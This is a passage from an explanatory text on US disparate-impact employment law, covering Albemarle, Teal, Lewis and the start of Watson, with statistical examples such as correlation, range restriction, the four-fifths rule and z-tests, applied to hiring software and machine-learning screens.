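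Stewart also criticized the supervisors' rankings. The supervisors were told to decide who did a better job "irrespective of the job that they were actually doing". Each group mixed several jobs, so one supervisor might have compared a machine operator's speed with a helper's reliability, while another favored the workers who gave him the least trouble. The Court could not tell what standard any of them had used, or whether they had used a consistent one at all. This was the most damaging fault, because better statistics could not have fixed it. Even if test scores had correlated perfectly with the rankings, that would not have shown that the test measured ability to do the job, since the standard behind the rankings was unknown.

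In machine learning, such a rating is called a label, the answer that the model learns to predict. If managers underrate Black employees, a model trained on their ratings can learn to give lower scores to applicants who resemble those employees. Developers usually check a model by comparing its predictions with ratings they kept out of the training data. That won't reveal the problem, because the same managers gave those ratings too, so a model that copies their bias can still appear very accurate.

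Albemarle did avoid one mistake by not showing the supervisors the test scores. If managers see the software's scores before they rate new employees, a high correlation between scores and ratings may show only that the managers trust the software. The current guidelines call for safeguards against scores influencing ratings in this way.

*Griggs* had left open whether an employer may test applicants for jobs they might hold later, and the study raised that question by focusing on jobs near the top of the ladders. Stewart adopted the EEOC's answer, which allows such testing if new employees will probably reach the higher job within a reasonable time in the great majority of cases. Otherwise the employer must test for a job at or near the entry level. The trial judge had not determined how fast workers at the mill were promoted, how much they learned from on-the-job training, or whether the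 company could have tested them when they came up for promotion. The current guidelines require only that a majority advance, and say that a reasonable time will seldom exceed five years. A bank would make Albemarle's mistake if it trained software to recognize future branch managers and used it to hire tellers, most of whom never manage a branch.

The study also tested experienced, nearly all white workers, whereas the applicants who would take the tests were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white. The EEOC wanted employers to report results separately for minority and nonminority workers wherever this was feasible. Stewart accepted that it probably wasn't feasible for the top jobs, because years of discrimination had kept Black workers out of them, but found that Albemarle had not clearly shown it was infeasible for lower-level jobs.

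A model trained on current employees has the same weakness. It may link good warehouse work to résumés that list the company's own stock-control system, but that experience comes from having worked there for years and is useless for judging outsiders. The company also doesn't know how the people it rejected would have performed. If past recruiters turned away almost everyone without a degree, the training data will contain almost no examples of how well such people do the work.

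Stewart noted in a footnote that plant officials had run the study just before the trial, without a neutral observer. He did not rule out studies that an interested party controls, but he wrote that courts must examine them "with great care". The same caution would apply to a vendor's study of its own product.

### Blackmun's and Burger's objections

Chief Justice Burger, who had given the EEOC's guidelines "great deference" in *Griggs*, dissented from what he called a "wooden application" of them. He argued that the guidelines in *Griggs* had interpreted particular words in section 703(h), and that the legislative history supported the interpretation. The guidelines in *Albemarle* covered how employers should prove that a test was job-related. They interpreted no section of the statute, and the agency had never submitted them for public comment. Burger would have given them the same weight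 as a qualified expert's testimony. The trial judge had heard experts on both sides and believed Albemarle's, and Burger thought the Court should respect that. He added that the American Psychological Association had questioned the rule about separate results for minority workers.

Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with sending the case back but objected to treating "absolute compliance" with the guidelines as essential. He wrote that no test predicts performance perfectly, and that tests can protect equal opportunity because they hold everyone to one standard. He feared that if validation became "impossibly expensive and complex", employers would give up testing and hire by a "subjective quota system".

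Burger had a good point about the guidelines' legal authority, but it does little to justify this study. Even without the guidelines, a careful expert would want to know what the supervisors meant by a "better job." Blackmun's worry about cost was realistic. An Albemarle official had cited the expense when explaining why he had not validated the Wonderlic test. A company with only a dozen people in a job also cannot learn much from studying them.

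A year later, in *Washington v. Davis*, the Court was more lenient and accepted a verbal test for police recruits in Washington, D.C., because of evidence that scores were related to performance in the training program. The dissent objected that the EEOC's guidelines, which the Court had endorsed earlier, required more. In an archived memorandum on later testing cases, however, the EEOC itself advises that a formal validation study is "not necessarily required". Under *Albemarle*, therefore, an employer that departs from the guidelines may still be able to defend its test, but it needs some other convincing evidence.

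### Three kinds of validity

In 1978, the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, and the Departments of Labor and Justice replaced two competing sets of federal guidelines with the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. These are still the standard reference, though a proposal to withdraw them is under review. They do not require employers to validate a selection procedure that has no adverse impact, which agencies usually judge by the four-fifths rule. If there is adverse impact, the employer generally has to validate the procedure, change it to remove the impact, or justify it in another way that federal law allows. The guidelines recognize three ways to validate a procedure.

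Albemarle tried to prove criterion-related validity, which requires data showing that test scores predict, or are significantly correlated with, important elements of job performance. The criterion is the measure of performance, such as errors, output, absences or a carefully designed rating. For the parcel company's reading test, it might be the number of misrouted parcels.

An employer shows content validity if the test is a representative sample of the job's important content. A trial shift of loading parcels would qualify, as would a typing test for a typist. This method is practical for small employers because it requires an analysis of the job but no correlation between test scores and job performance. An employer can't use it alone to defend a test of intelligence, personality, judgment or leadership, because such tests rely on inferences about what goes on in someone's mind. It also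 doesn't cover skills that a new employee will learn on the job.

Construct validity concerns an underlying trait, or construct, that matters for the work. Suppose a port wants to test crane operators for spatial ability. It would have to identify the tasks that depend on spatial ability, show that its test measures that ability, and show that people with more of it perform those tasks better. The last step normally requires at least one criterion-related study, so an employer normally still needs performance data. The guidelines call establishing construct validity an "extensive and arduous effort".

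A coding exercise that software grades automatically might have content validity for a programming job. The user of a model that infers "leadership potential" from a résumé or a recorded interview could not rely on content validity, and would normally need data on job performance. The eCFR text, which the agencies wrote in 1978, has two warnings about such data that apply well to machine learning.

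The guidelines address what programmers now call overfitting. If an analyst picks the weights that work best in one group of workers, some of those weights will reflect chance features of that group, and the scores will look more accurate than they are. The guidelines recommend using a large sample or cross-validation, which means testing the weights on people whose data did not help to set them.

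They also warn against relying on a weak correlation from a very large study if the procedure has a large adverse impact. In a sample of 10,000 people, a correlation of only 0.02 is statistically significant at the usual level. Chance probably didn't produce such a correlation, but it would be almost useless for choosing between two applicants.

### Correlation and restriction of range

A correlation coefficient, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Suppose the parcel company hires eight loaders regardless of their reading scores and later counts how many parcels each one loads correctly in an hour.

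| Loader | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Correct parcels per hour | 130 | 110 | 140 | 120 | 170 | 150 | 180 | 160 |

To find *r*, take each loader's distance from the average score (4.5) and from the average output (145), multiply the two distances, and add up the results for all eight loaders. The total is 320. It is positive because loaders with above-average scores also had above-average output. Then divide by the largest total that numbers with this much spread could produce, which is 420:

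r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²] = 320 / 420 ≈ 0.76

Now suppose the company had hired only people who scored 5 or more. It would have data on loaders E to H alone, and among those four the correlation is exactly zero. The test separates strong loaders from weak ones, but a study of the company's employees would suggest that it was worthless, because the weak ones never got in. This is restriction of range. (The fall all the way to zero is a quirk of using so few people. In a large group the correlation would normally shrink without disappearing.)

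Psychologists often correct for the missing range. If *U* is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among the workers studied, a standard formula for people hired on the test itself is:

corrected r = rU / √[1 + r²(U² − 1)]

An observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.43 if *U* is 1.5, but only 0.33 if *U* is 1.1. The result therefore depends heavily on an estimate of how varied the applicants were.

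Albemarle's trial judge had relied on this idea. He reasoned that a test that works within a narrow range of competence is more likely to work across a broad one, and Burger quoted him in dissent. The reasoning is sound in principle, but the range at the mill may not have been very narrow. The company's own expert testified that some of the workers had scored so low that Albemarle could not have been using very high cut-offs when it hired or promoted them. Correcting for range also would not have fixed the vague rankings.

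### How well tests predict performance

The same correction is now central to a dispute over how well hiring tests work in general. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarized decades of research by others who had pooled the results of many validation studies. They put the correlation with job performance at 0.51 both for general mental ability tests, such as the Wonderlic, and for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers by set rules. Their estimates included corrections for restriction of range and for unreliable performance ratings.

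Many psychologists accepted these figures until Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that the relationships were "considerably lower than previously thought". They estimated 0.31 for general mental ability tests and 0.42 for structured interviews. They objected mainly that earlier researchers had applied large range corrections to concurrent studies. Workers in a concurrent study take the test after they have been hired, usually by some other method, so their scores may vary almost as much as those of applicants. In that case *U* is close to 1 and there is little to correct. The professional society for industrial psychologists, SIOP, reported the finding under the headline *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* and suggested that structured interviews may be the best predictor.

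If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, then under the older estimate of 0.51, someone with an above-average score has about a 67% chance of being an above-average worker, compared with 50% for someone picked at random. Under the newer estimate of 0.31, the chance is about 60%.

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputed the advice not to correct concurrent studies. The disagreement is largely about how much earlier hiring had narrowed the range of people in those studies, which is hard to establish because many of the original studies did not record how varied the applicants were. Another criticism is that the new estimate for mental ability tests does not account for job complexity. The true average may well lie between the two estimates. The tests have some value under either estimate, but neither would have won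 the case for Albemarle, which had to show that its tests worked for its own jobs.

The ranking of methods may matter more in court than the exact numbers. Structured interviews usually produce smaller racial gaps than mental ability tests do. If they also predict performance at least as well, a rejected applicant could propose them as a plausible alternative.

A test with an adverse impact doesn't necessarily reduce minority hiring. In *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2008), the economists David Autor and David Scarborough studied a retailer whose 1,363 stores switched within about a year from informal screening to a computerized personality test. Because the stores switched at different times, the economists could compare those with the test to those still without it. Minority applicants scored lower on average, but the minority share of hires did not measurably change. Employees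 hired with the test stayed in the job at least 10% longer, with about the same gain for minority and white workers.

Autor and Scarborough thought the most likely explanation was that store managers had already been turning down minority applicants at a similar rate. The test picked better workers within each group without widening the gap between groups. This finding supports Blackmun's view that testing can improve on informal judgment, at least for choosing good workers. Such a test can still be challenged under Title VII, because courts compare the outcomes of different groups, not the outcomes before and after an employer adopts a test. The study also covered only one company and one kind of job, and its main measure of performance was length of service.

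### Alternatives as evidence of pretext

The third step in a disparate-impact case also comes from *Albemarle*. Stewart wrote that after an employer proves its test is job-related, workers can still show that another method, without a similar racial effect, would serve the employer's interest in "efficient and trustworthy workmanship". Such a showing would be evidence that the employer was using its test as a "pretext" for discrimination.

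The word "pretext" fits badly with *Griggs*. Stewart took it from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), a disparate-treatment case, where it means a false reason that hides the real one. An employer that keeps a worse test may want to exclude Black applicants, or it may not know about the alternative. If the alternative matters only as evidence of motive, an employer that honestly didn't know about it should win. But *Griggs*'s focus on consequences suggests that the third step is a separate route to liability, in which case the employer's honesty is irrelevant.

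The Court did not have to choose between these readings, because Albemarle had failed at the second step. It sent the case back and noted that the workers had not known they could present evidence of alternatives. Congress later wrote the step on alternatives into Title VII without using the word "pretext".

Under the EEOC's text of the Uniform Guidelines, an employer that conducts a validity study should look for suitable alternatives as part of it, including other ways of using the same test. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. The parcel company, for example, could use the reading test only to screen out people who can't read labels, instead of ranking everyone by score. If ranking has a greater adverse impact than a pass mark, an employer needs stronger evidence to justify it.

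### Back pay without bad faith

The Court's other main holding concerned back pay, the wages workers had lost through discrimination. It grew out of the seniority system but applies to Title VII cases generally. In 1966 the workers had told the trial court that they were not asking for money for the whole class, but in June 1970 they asked for back pay. The trial judge refused because he found that Albemarle had not acted in bad faith and that the late request would put the company at an unfair disadvantage.

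Stewart rejected the first reason. Back pay compensates workers and gives employers a reason to examine their own practices, and a judge may refuse it only on grounds that would not defeat those purposes if every court applied them. A worker loses the same wages whether or not the employer meant well. Requiring bad faith would turn back pay into "a punishment for moral turpitude". Congress had modeled the remedy on federal labor law, under which the National Labor Relations Board had awarded back pay as a matter of course since the 1930s. The Supreme Court left the lower courts to decide whether the workers' change of position had harmed Albemarle and whether it was excusable.

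Burger and Blackmun also disagreed with the majority about good faith. Blackmun gave the example of an employer that discriminated against women because a state law required it to. Such a company had no lawful alternative and gained nothing, so he thought a judge should be able to consider its good faith. Burger argued that if employers must pay even after trying to follow the law, they will have little reason to abandon doubtful practices before a court orders them to. His argument overlooks that an employer that drops a practice early stops adding to the back pay it owes, which gives it a reason to act before it loses in court.

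Justice William Rehnquist joined Stewart's opinion but warned against making back pay automatic. If courts awarded it for every violation, it would look like ordinary damages, and the Constitution might then entitle either side to a jury trial.

Back pay can reach back no more than two years before someone files a charge with the EEOC, and courts subtract what the worker earned, or could reasonably have earned, elsewhere. But the Court confirmed that members of a class can receive back pay without filing their own charges. An employer that buys hiring software believing it is fair could therefore owe back pay to many applicants who never complained, if a court finds that the software unlawfully kept them out.

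## Connecticut v. Teal: each stage of selection counts

The employers in *Griggs* and *Albemarle* had very few Black workers in their better jobs. Connecticut's welfare department, by contrast, promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white ones, even though Black candidates had failed its written exam at more than twice the white rate. The state argued that this final result, the "bottom line", was a complete defense to any claim about the exam. In June 1982 the Supreme Court rejected that defense by five votes to four.

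### The exam and the promotions

Winnie Teal, Rose Walker, Edith Latney and Grace Clark were Black employees who had worked as provisional welfare supervisors for almost two years, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). To keep the job permanently, they had to pass a written exam, which 329 employees took in December 1978. The pass mark was 65, and all four failed, which excluded them from further consideration however well they had done the job. They sued in April 1979, claiming that the exam disproportionately screened out Black candidates and was unrelated to a supervisor's work.

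The state made its promotions more than a year later, about a month before the trial. Managers considered each candidate's past performance, supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. Normally they could choose only from the highest scorers on the exam. The state's lawyer, Bernard McGovern, told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that this time there were 46 vacancies, enough to let managers choose anyone who had passed. The exam therefore mainly determined who was eligible for promotion.

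| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among all who took the exam | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The last ratio is the product of the other two (0.68 × 2.49 ≈ 1.70). The advantage at the second stage more than offset the disadvantage at the first, so anyone who looked only at the final promotions would not have seen the exam's effect.

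The appeals court said the state had used an affirmative-action program to ensure a significant number of minority supervisors. McGovern denied that managers had considered race, which he said would have broken state law. His denial is hard to believe, because 11 Black candidates became supervisors, and only about five would have if managers had promoted the same share of each group's candidates who passed the test.

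### The four-fifths rule

The usual starting point for judging whether a gap counts as adverse impact is section 4D of the Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC (2024) publishes among its regulations. It relies on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. New York City's audit law also uses this ratio for hiring software. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact.

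White candidates had the highest pass rate on the exam, so the impact ratio for Black candidates was 54.2 ÷ 79.5, or 0.68. Connecticut did not dispute that this failed the four-fifths rule of thumb. Black candidates had the highest promotion rate, so the impact ratio for white candidates was 13.5 ÷ 22.9, or 0.59. By the rule of thumb alone, the promotions had an adverse impact on white candidates. One justice asked McGovern whether any white candidates had complained, and he knew of none.

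The four-fifths rule guides enforcement and does not define what is illegal. Under the guidelines, a gap too small to break the rule can still be adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A gap that breaks the rule may not be adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and could easily be due to chance, or if a special recruiting drive has brought in an unusual mix of minority or female applicants. For example, an employer that advertises widely to attract Black applicants might get many who are less prepared than usual, which would lower their selection rate.

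*Teal* shows the problem with small numbers. The opinion lists three candidates as Indian, two of whom passed, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. If one more had failed, the ratio would have been 0.42, but one person's score is too little evidence to conclude anything about the exam.

### Statistical significance

Courts deal with this problem by asking how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. For two pass rates, the standard method is the two-proportion test:

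z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' pass rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of candidates, and p is the pass rate for both groups together. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation of the gap, a measure of how much it would normally vary by luck if the two groups were equally likely to pass. In *Teal*, 232 of the 307 Black and white candidates passed, so p is 0.756:

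z = (0.795 − 0.542) / √[0.756 × 0.244 × (1/259 + 1/48)] = 0.254 / 0.0675 ≈ 3.8

The gap on the exam was 3.8 standard deviations. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about twice in 10,000 exams. The gap in final promotions was only 1.7 standard deviations, which chance would match or exceed about 9% of the time. Black candidates' advantage in the final result was therefore less certain than their disadvantage on the exam, despite the striking ratio.

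The Supreme Court had introduced this kind of arithmetic five years before *Teal*, in two cases about intentional discrimination. *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977) concerned grand juries in Hidalgo County, Texas, where about 79% of the population was Mexican American. Over 11 years the county summoned 870 people for grand jury service, and 339 of them were Mexican American. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of about 12, so 339 was 29 standard deviations below the expected number. The Court explained in a footnote that in large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. Courts in employment cases have used this footnote ever since. Two standard deviations corresponds roughly to the 5% significance level that researchers use and that Albemarle's psychologist used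 in his study.

The other case, *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), showed how much the statistical result depends on the comparison group. Over two school years, a district outside St. Louis hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black. Compared with the share of Black teachers in the whole area, 15.4%, the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. But the city of St. Louis was making a special effort to hire Black teachers. Without the city, the share was 5.7% and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations, which chance might explain. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide which comparison was right. This problem did not arise in *Teal* because the exam takers were known.

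### When the two measures disagree

For the exam in *Teal*, the impact ratio and the significance test agreed. They often don't, because the number of candidates heavily affects the significance test but not the ratio. The second and third rows in the table are invented.

| Selection procedure | Black candidates passing | White candidates passing | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's exam | 26 of 48 | 206 of 259 | 0.68 | 3.8 |
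| Interview at a small firm | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.71 | 0.9 |
| Software at a large retailer | 4,800 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.8 |

The small firm fails the four-fifths rule even though two people's results account for its whole gap, while the retailer passes easily with a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

When samples are small, courts have generally required statistical significance. In *Fudge v. City of Providence Fire Department* (1985), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, refused to find adverse impact from a difference in pass rates because the sample was too small to rule out chance. This protects employers from lawsuits over a few unlucky results, but it can also make real discrimination at small companies almost impossible to prove. If all six white applicants pass a test and only three of six Black applicants do, even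 that gap isn't significant, because chance would produce one as wide about 18% of the time. The guidelines partly address this by allowing evidence from a longer period, or from other places that use the same procedure in the same way.

Large samples have divided the courts more. *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991) concerned an exam for police sergeants in New York and New Jersey, which 50 of 64 Black candidates and 455 of 508 white candidates passed. The impact ratio was 0.87, but z was 2.7. The Second Circuit decided that the pass rates did not show adverse impact, partly because the difference would not have been significant if two more Black candidates had passed. It still let the officers pursue their claim about the exam's effect on candidates' places on the promotion list.

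The First Circuit took a stricter view in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case about testing police officers' hair for cocaine. Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive, compared with 0.3% of white ones. More than 98% of each group passed, so the impact ratio was about 0.99. But the samples were large enough that chance was not a plausible explanation for the gap. The court held that the officers had shown adverse impact and refused to make them prove that the gap was also large in practical terms. The decision is easier to understand from the failure rates, because Black officers were more than four times as likely to fail, and they could lose their jobs for failing.

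The Sixth Circuit likewise found adverse impact where an exam satisfied the four-fifths rule, in *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005). No court is bound to treat a ratio of 0.80 as safe. Widely used hiring software can process so many applicants that even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. A vendor's claim that its product "passes the four-fifths rule" may therefore be true and still give the customer little protection in court, especially in the First Circuit. An employer elsewhere could reasonably argue that a gap of two percentage points is too small to matter, but it would have to make that argument in court.

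### Brennan's individuals and Powell's groups

Everyone in *Teal* accepted that the exam had an adverse impact, and the trial judge had found evidence of a discriminatory motive "wholly absent". The justices disagreed about whether the fair overall result meant that the exam's adverse impact did not matter.

Justice Brennan relied on section 703(a)(2), which refers to depriving "any individual of employment opportunities". He concluded from these words that a person can lose an opportunity before anyone makes the final decision, as the four plaintiffs did when they failed the exam. He also concluded that the protection belongs to each individual, so promoting other Black candidates does not make up for one person's loss. Title VII entitled the plaintiffs to compete on the basis of job-related criteria.

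The state argued that it had classified people only when it chose whom to promote. At oral argument, Justice John Paul Stevens asked whether balanced promotions would excuse an exam on which Black candidates needed 75 to pass and white candidates needed 65. McGovern, the state's lawyer, conceded that they would not, because the exam would be discriminatory on its face. Stevens then asked why an exam that was unrelated to the job and produced the same results should be treated differently. McGovern answered that the state had written a new exam and could not have known its effects in advance. That is a good defense to a charge of intentional discrimination, but after *Griggs* it was a weak defense to a disparate-impact claim.

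Brennan also compared the case with earlier ones. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), a company refused to hire women with preschool children, although 75 to 80% of the people it hired for the job were women. The Court did not accept the hiring of other women as an excuse. The company's rule explicitly treated women differently, but Brennan thought that hiring others of the same race or sex was no better an answer to someone excluded by a neutral practice.

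The federal government also sided with the state, but on a different ground. It suggested that section 703(h) protected the exam because, given the final promotions, Connecticut had not "used" it to discriminate. Brennan replied, much as Judge Heebe had reasoned before *Griggs*, that an employer uses a test to discriminate when it gives one that has an adverse impact and is unrelated to the job. In Brennan's view, later efforts to compensate do not change that.

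Justice Lewis Powell, joined in dissent by Burger, Rehnquist and Sandra Day O'Connor, thought the majority had confused disparate impact with disparate treatment. He argued that a disparate-impact claim depends on what happened to a group. The plaintiffs had built their case on the group's exam results, so in his view they could not object when the state answered with the group's results from the whole process.

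He had a point about the theory. Fifty-three white candidates also failed the exam. If the exam was unrelated to the job, it excluded them as arbitrarily as it did Teal, but they could not make the same claim because white candidates as a group did well. So a right that Brennan described as belonging to individuals existed only because of their group's statistics. McConnell's *Affirmative Action after Teal* remarks on how odd it was to see the Court's liberals stress the individual's right to opportunity in a case like this.

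Powell's argument doesn't show that the final promotion figures were the right ones to use. The difference in pass rates was evidence about the exam, and the managers' later choices didn't make the exam a better measure of supervisors. Those choices only reduced the number of Black candidates who lost out overall. Favoring some of the 26 who passed didn't help the 22 who failed. Brennan's reading also fits the word "opportunities" more naturally than Powell's.

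Powell also shared Blackmun's worry in *Albemarle* that the cost of defending tests would push employers toward quotas, especially poor cities and states. He was right that *Teal* removed an incentive for fair overall results, since balanced hiring no longer protected an employer whose exam had not been validated. But the bottom-line defense had itself encouraged quotas, because the easiest way to qualify for it was to keep the exam and adjust the selections afterward. In Connecticut, white candidates who passed had much worse odds of promotion than Black candidates who passed, and the defense would have rewarded the state for that difference.

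The Court sent the case back to the lower courts, where Connecticut could still try to defend the exam by showing that it was job-related, using the kinds of evidence that *Albemarle* had called for. Brennan also agreed that in disparate-treatment cases, a balanced workforce can help an employer rebut a claim of discriminatory motive.

### What remained of the agencies' bottom-line policy

The state's defense had a basis in section 4C of the Uniform Guidelines. Under that section, if a selection process as a whole has no adverse impact, federal agencies will not usually expect the employer to examine or validate its separate parts, and will not take enforcement action over them. The exceptions are parts that perpetuate job assignments caused by past discrimination, and requirements that courts or agencies have already found unrelated to similar jobs, such as minimum heights. The agencies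 may also act in other unusual circumstances.

This policy governed which cases the government would bring. In 1979 the agencies had explained that the bottom-line concept was "not a rule of law" and did not affect the EEOC's duty to investigate individual charges, a passage Brennan quoted in a footnote. *Teal* left the policy in place but made it much less useful to employers. An agency could still decide not to sue over one stage of a process with balanced overall results, but a rejected worker could sue anyway, and the employer could not use the policy as a defense.

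Section 4C was still in the regulations more than 40 years after Teal, and an employer that read only the guidelines could easily misjudge its legal position. In 2026, the Office of Personnel Management removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring rules after the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines rested on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected that a final rule rescinding the agency's part of the guidelines would be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027.

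Rescinding the Uniform Guidelines would remove the four-fifths rule and the bottom-line policy from the EEOC's rulebook, but it would not change *Teal*. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that plaintiffs would still have the selection data and could still bring statistical evidence. Doing so might be slightly easier, because employers would have no official rule of thumb to cite. Judges would probably rely more on significance tests, which come from their own precedents.

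### Lewis v. Chicago: each use of a cut-off

The exam in *Teal* excluded people once, but many employers hire from a list of scores for years, which raises the question of when a rejected applicant must complain. Chicago gave a firefighter exam to more than 26,000 people in 1995. The passing score was 65, but the city called those who scored 89 or more "well qualified" and hired only from that group until it ran out. The city set this cut-off against the advice of its own expert, according to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund's *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2014), and a federal judge later found it "statistically meaningless". The city used the cut-off in 11 rounds of hiring from 1996 to 2002.

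The well-qualified group was 75.8% white and 11.5% Black, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Timeliness of Disparate Impact Discrimination Claims Filed Under Title VII* (2010). Chicago conceded that its use of the cut-off had an adverse impact.

Where an employer sets the cut-off can matter as much as the test. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and one group's average is half a standard deviation lower. With a cut-off one standard deviation below the higher group's average, 84% of that group and 69% of the other pass, for an impact ratio of 0.82. With the same test and applicants, raising the cut-off to the higher group's average lowers the ratio to 0.62, and raising it by another standard deviation lowers it to 0.42. An employer that raises a cut-off just to have fewer applications to read can therefore create an adverse impact.

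Black applicants who had scored between 65 and 88 filed with the EEOC in 1997, almost two years after the exam. They had 300 days to file, and the city argued that this period had begun when it sorted the scores. The Seventh Circuit agreed, treating the later hiring as the "automatic consequence" of that earlier decision.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in 2010. Under the 1991 statute, a plaintiff must show that an employer "uses" a practice that causes a disparate impact, and Chicago used the cut-off every time it passed over the lower group to hire a new class of firefighters. Each round of hiring could therefore be a new violation with its own filing deadline. The Court distinguished *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), in which a woman had sued over low pay that she blamed on discriminatory decisions years earlier. She claimed disparate treatment, so she had to prove intentional discrimination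 within the filing period. The Chicago applicants did not have to prove intent, and the cut-off had its effect again in each round.

Chicago complained that employers would now face suits over practices they had used for years, when witnesses and records might be gone. The Court answered that the city's reading also had a strange result, because an employer that faced no charge in the first 300 days could keep using an unlawful test forever. The city's reading might also push workers to sue before anyone knew whether a new practice did any harm. The justices thought Congress would have to fix any problem with the statute.

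The trial court had certified a class of more than 6,000 people, ordered the city to hire 132 of them and awarded back pay to the rest. When the case returned to the Seventh Circuit, *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2011) upheld the judgment for the applicants, most of whose claims were on time. The court noted that hiring the highest scorers first might have served a business necessity. But Chicago had instead picked at random from everyone who scored above 89, which made it hard to argue that small differences in scores were important.

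### A software screen before human review

Employers often use software to screen candidates, as Connecticut used its exam. Suppose an insurance company receives applications for claims jobs from 1,000 white and 400 Black people. Its software scores them all and advances 500 of the white applicants (50%) and 120 of the Black applicants (30%), for an impact ratio of 0.60. Recruiters then interview everyone who advanced and hire 50 white and 24 Black applicants. The final selection rates are 5% and 6%, so the company's annual report shows no disparity against Black applicants.

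Under *Teal*, the company would still have to justify the software. The 280 Black applicants whom the software rejected never reached a recruiter, and the success of 24 others doesn't remedy their exclusion. Having humans make every hiring decision wouldn't change this. Connecticut's managers also made every promotion decision, but they considered only people who had passed the exam. If the recruiters had deliberately favored Black applicants to balance the results, white applicants whom the company rejected might also bring disparate-treatment claims.

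The company would be in a stronger position if the software rejected nobody and recruiters treated its score as one consideration among several. In *Teal*, the Court upheld a claim about a "pass-fail barrier", and Powell suggested in his dissent that an employer could avoid the ruling by making test results part of a single overall decision. The employer would then answer only for the effect of that decision. A vendor might conclude that it should sell rankings and let its customers decide whom to reject.

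That would work only if recruiters looked at everyone. With 1,400 applications and one afternoon, a recruiter may open the first 50 and stop. The applicant in 51st place has then met a barrier, whether or not it is labeled as one. The system's logs would normally show which applications the recruiter opened, and a plaintiff could use them to calculate a selection rate for having an application opened, just as Teal's lawyers used the pass rates.

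Under *Lewis*, if the insurance company stores its scores and fills new vacancies each month from applicants above 80, each round may be a new use of the cut-off. An applicant who scored 75 in January might still be able to file a charge about hiring in December, provided that she was still under consideration and the cut-off had an adverse impact in that round. A company therefore can't assume that it is too late for a complaint just because it bought its software years ago and has never received one.

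## Watson v. Fort Worth Bank: subjective judgments are covered

*Griggs*, *Albemarle* and *Teal* were about tests and diploma requirements, which an employer can apply to everyone in the same way. Many employers instead let a supervisor decide whom to promote. It was unclear whether disparate impact covered such judgments until 1988, when Clara Watson's suit against a Texas bank established that it did.

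### Four promotions

In 1973, Fort Worth Bank & Trust, which had about 80 employees, hired Watson, a Black woman. By February 1980 she was a commercial teller. Over the next year she applied for four supervisory jobs, and white colleagues got all of them, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Clara Watson, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust, Defendant-appellee* (1986).

The first job went to Richard Burt, who already supervised the bookkeeping department. Pat Cullar got the second and third. She had worked at the bank for two and a half years to Watson's six and a half, but had spent almost 18 years at another bank. The fourth went to Kevin Brown, who had joined as a part-time teller in October 1979 and had once supervised teenage seasonal workers at the Six Flags amusement park. The bank had defended its earlier choices by citing experience, but Brown clearly had less experience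 than Watson, and the bank relied mainly on Cullar's recommendation of him.

The bank's supervisors, all of them white, made these decisions, and senior managers rarely overruled them. Judge Irving Goldberg, who dissented in the appeals court, found no written guidelines for promotion. Supervisors also rated each employee every year on qualities such as "drive", with a maximum score of 104. When Watson and Cullar competed for the second job, Watson's rating was 70 and Cullar's was 72.

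Watson's expert examined the bank's records and found that, over more than four years, it had offered jobs to 16.7% of 533 white applicants and 4.2% of 144 Black applicants. That is an impact ratio of 0.25 and a gap of about 3.8 standard deviations. Black employees' ratings averaged 11 to 15 points lower than their coworkers', and the gap was more than 30 points after the expert adjusted for experience and starting grade. The trial judge set the hiring figures aside because the bank's workforce was 13.1% Black, compared with 11.8% of the county's population. The appeals court had "grave concern" about that comparison, which ignored who had applied.

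The judge treated Watson's own claim as one of disparate treatment and believed the bank's reasons. The Fifth Circuit affirmed that part of his ruling because its recent precedents allowed only disparate-treatment claims against discretionary promotions. It did so reluctantly, quoting an earlier panel that preferred the opposite rule but was bound by precedent.

### Whether discretion is a practice

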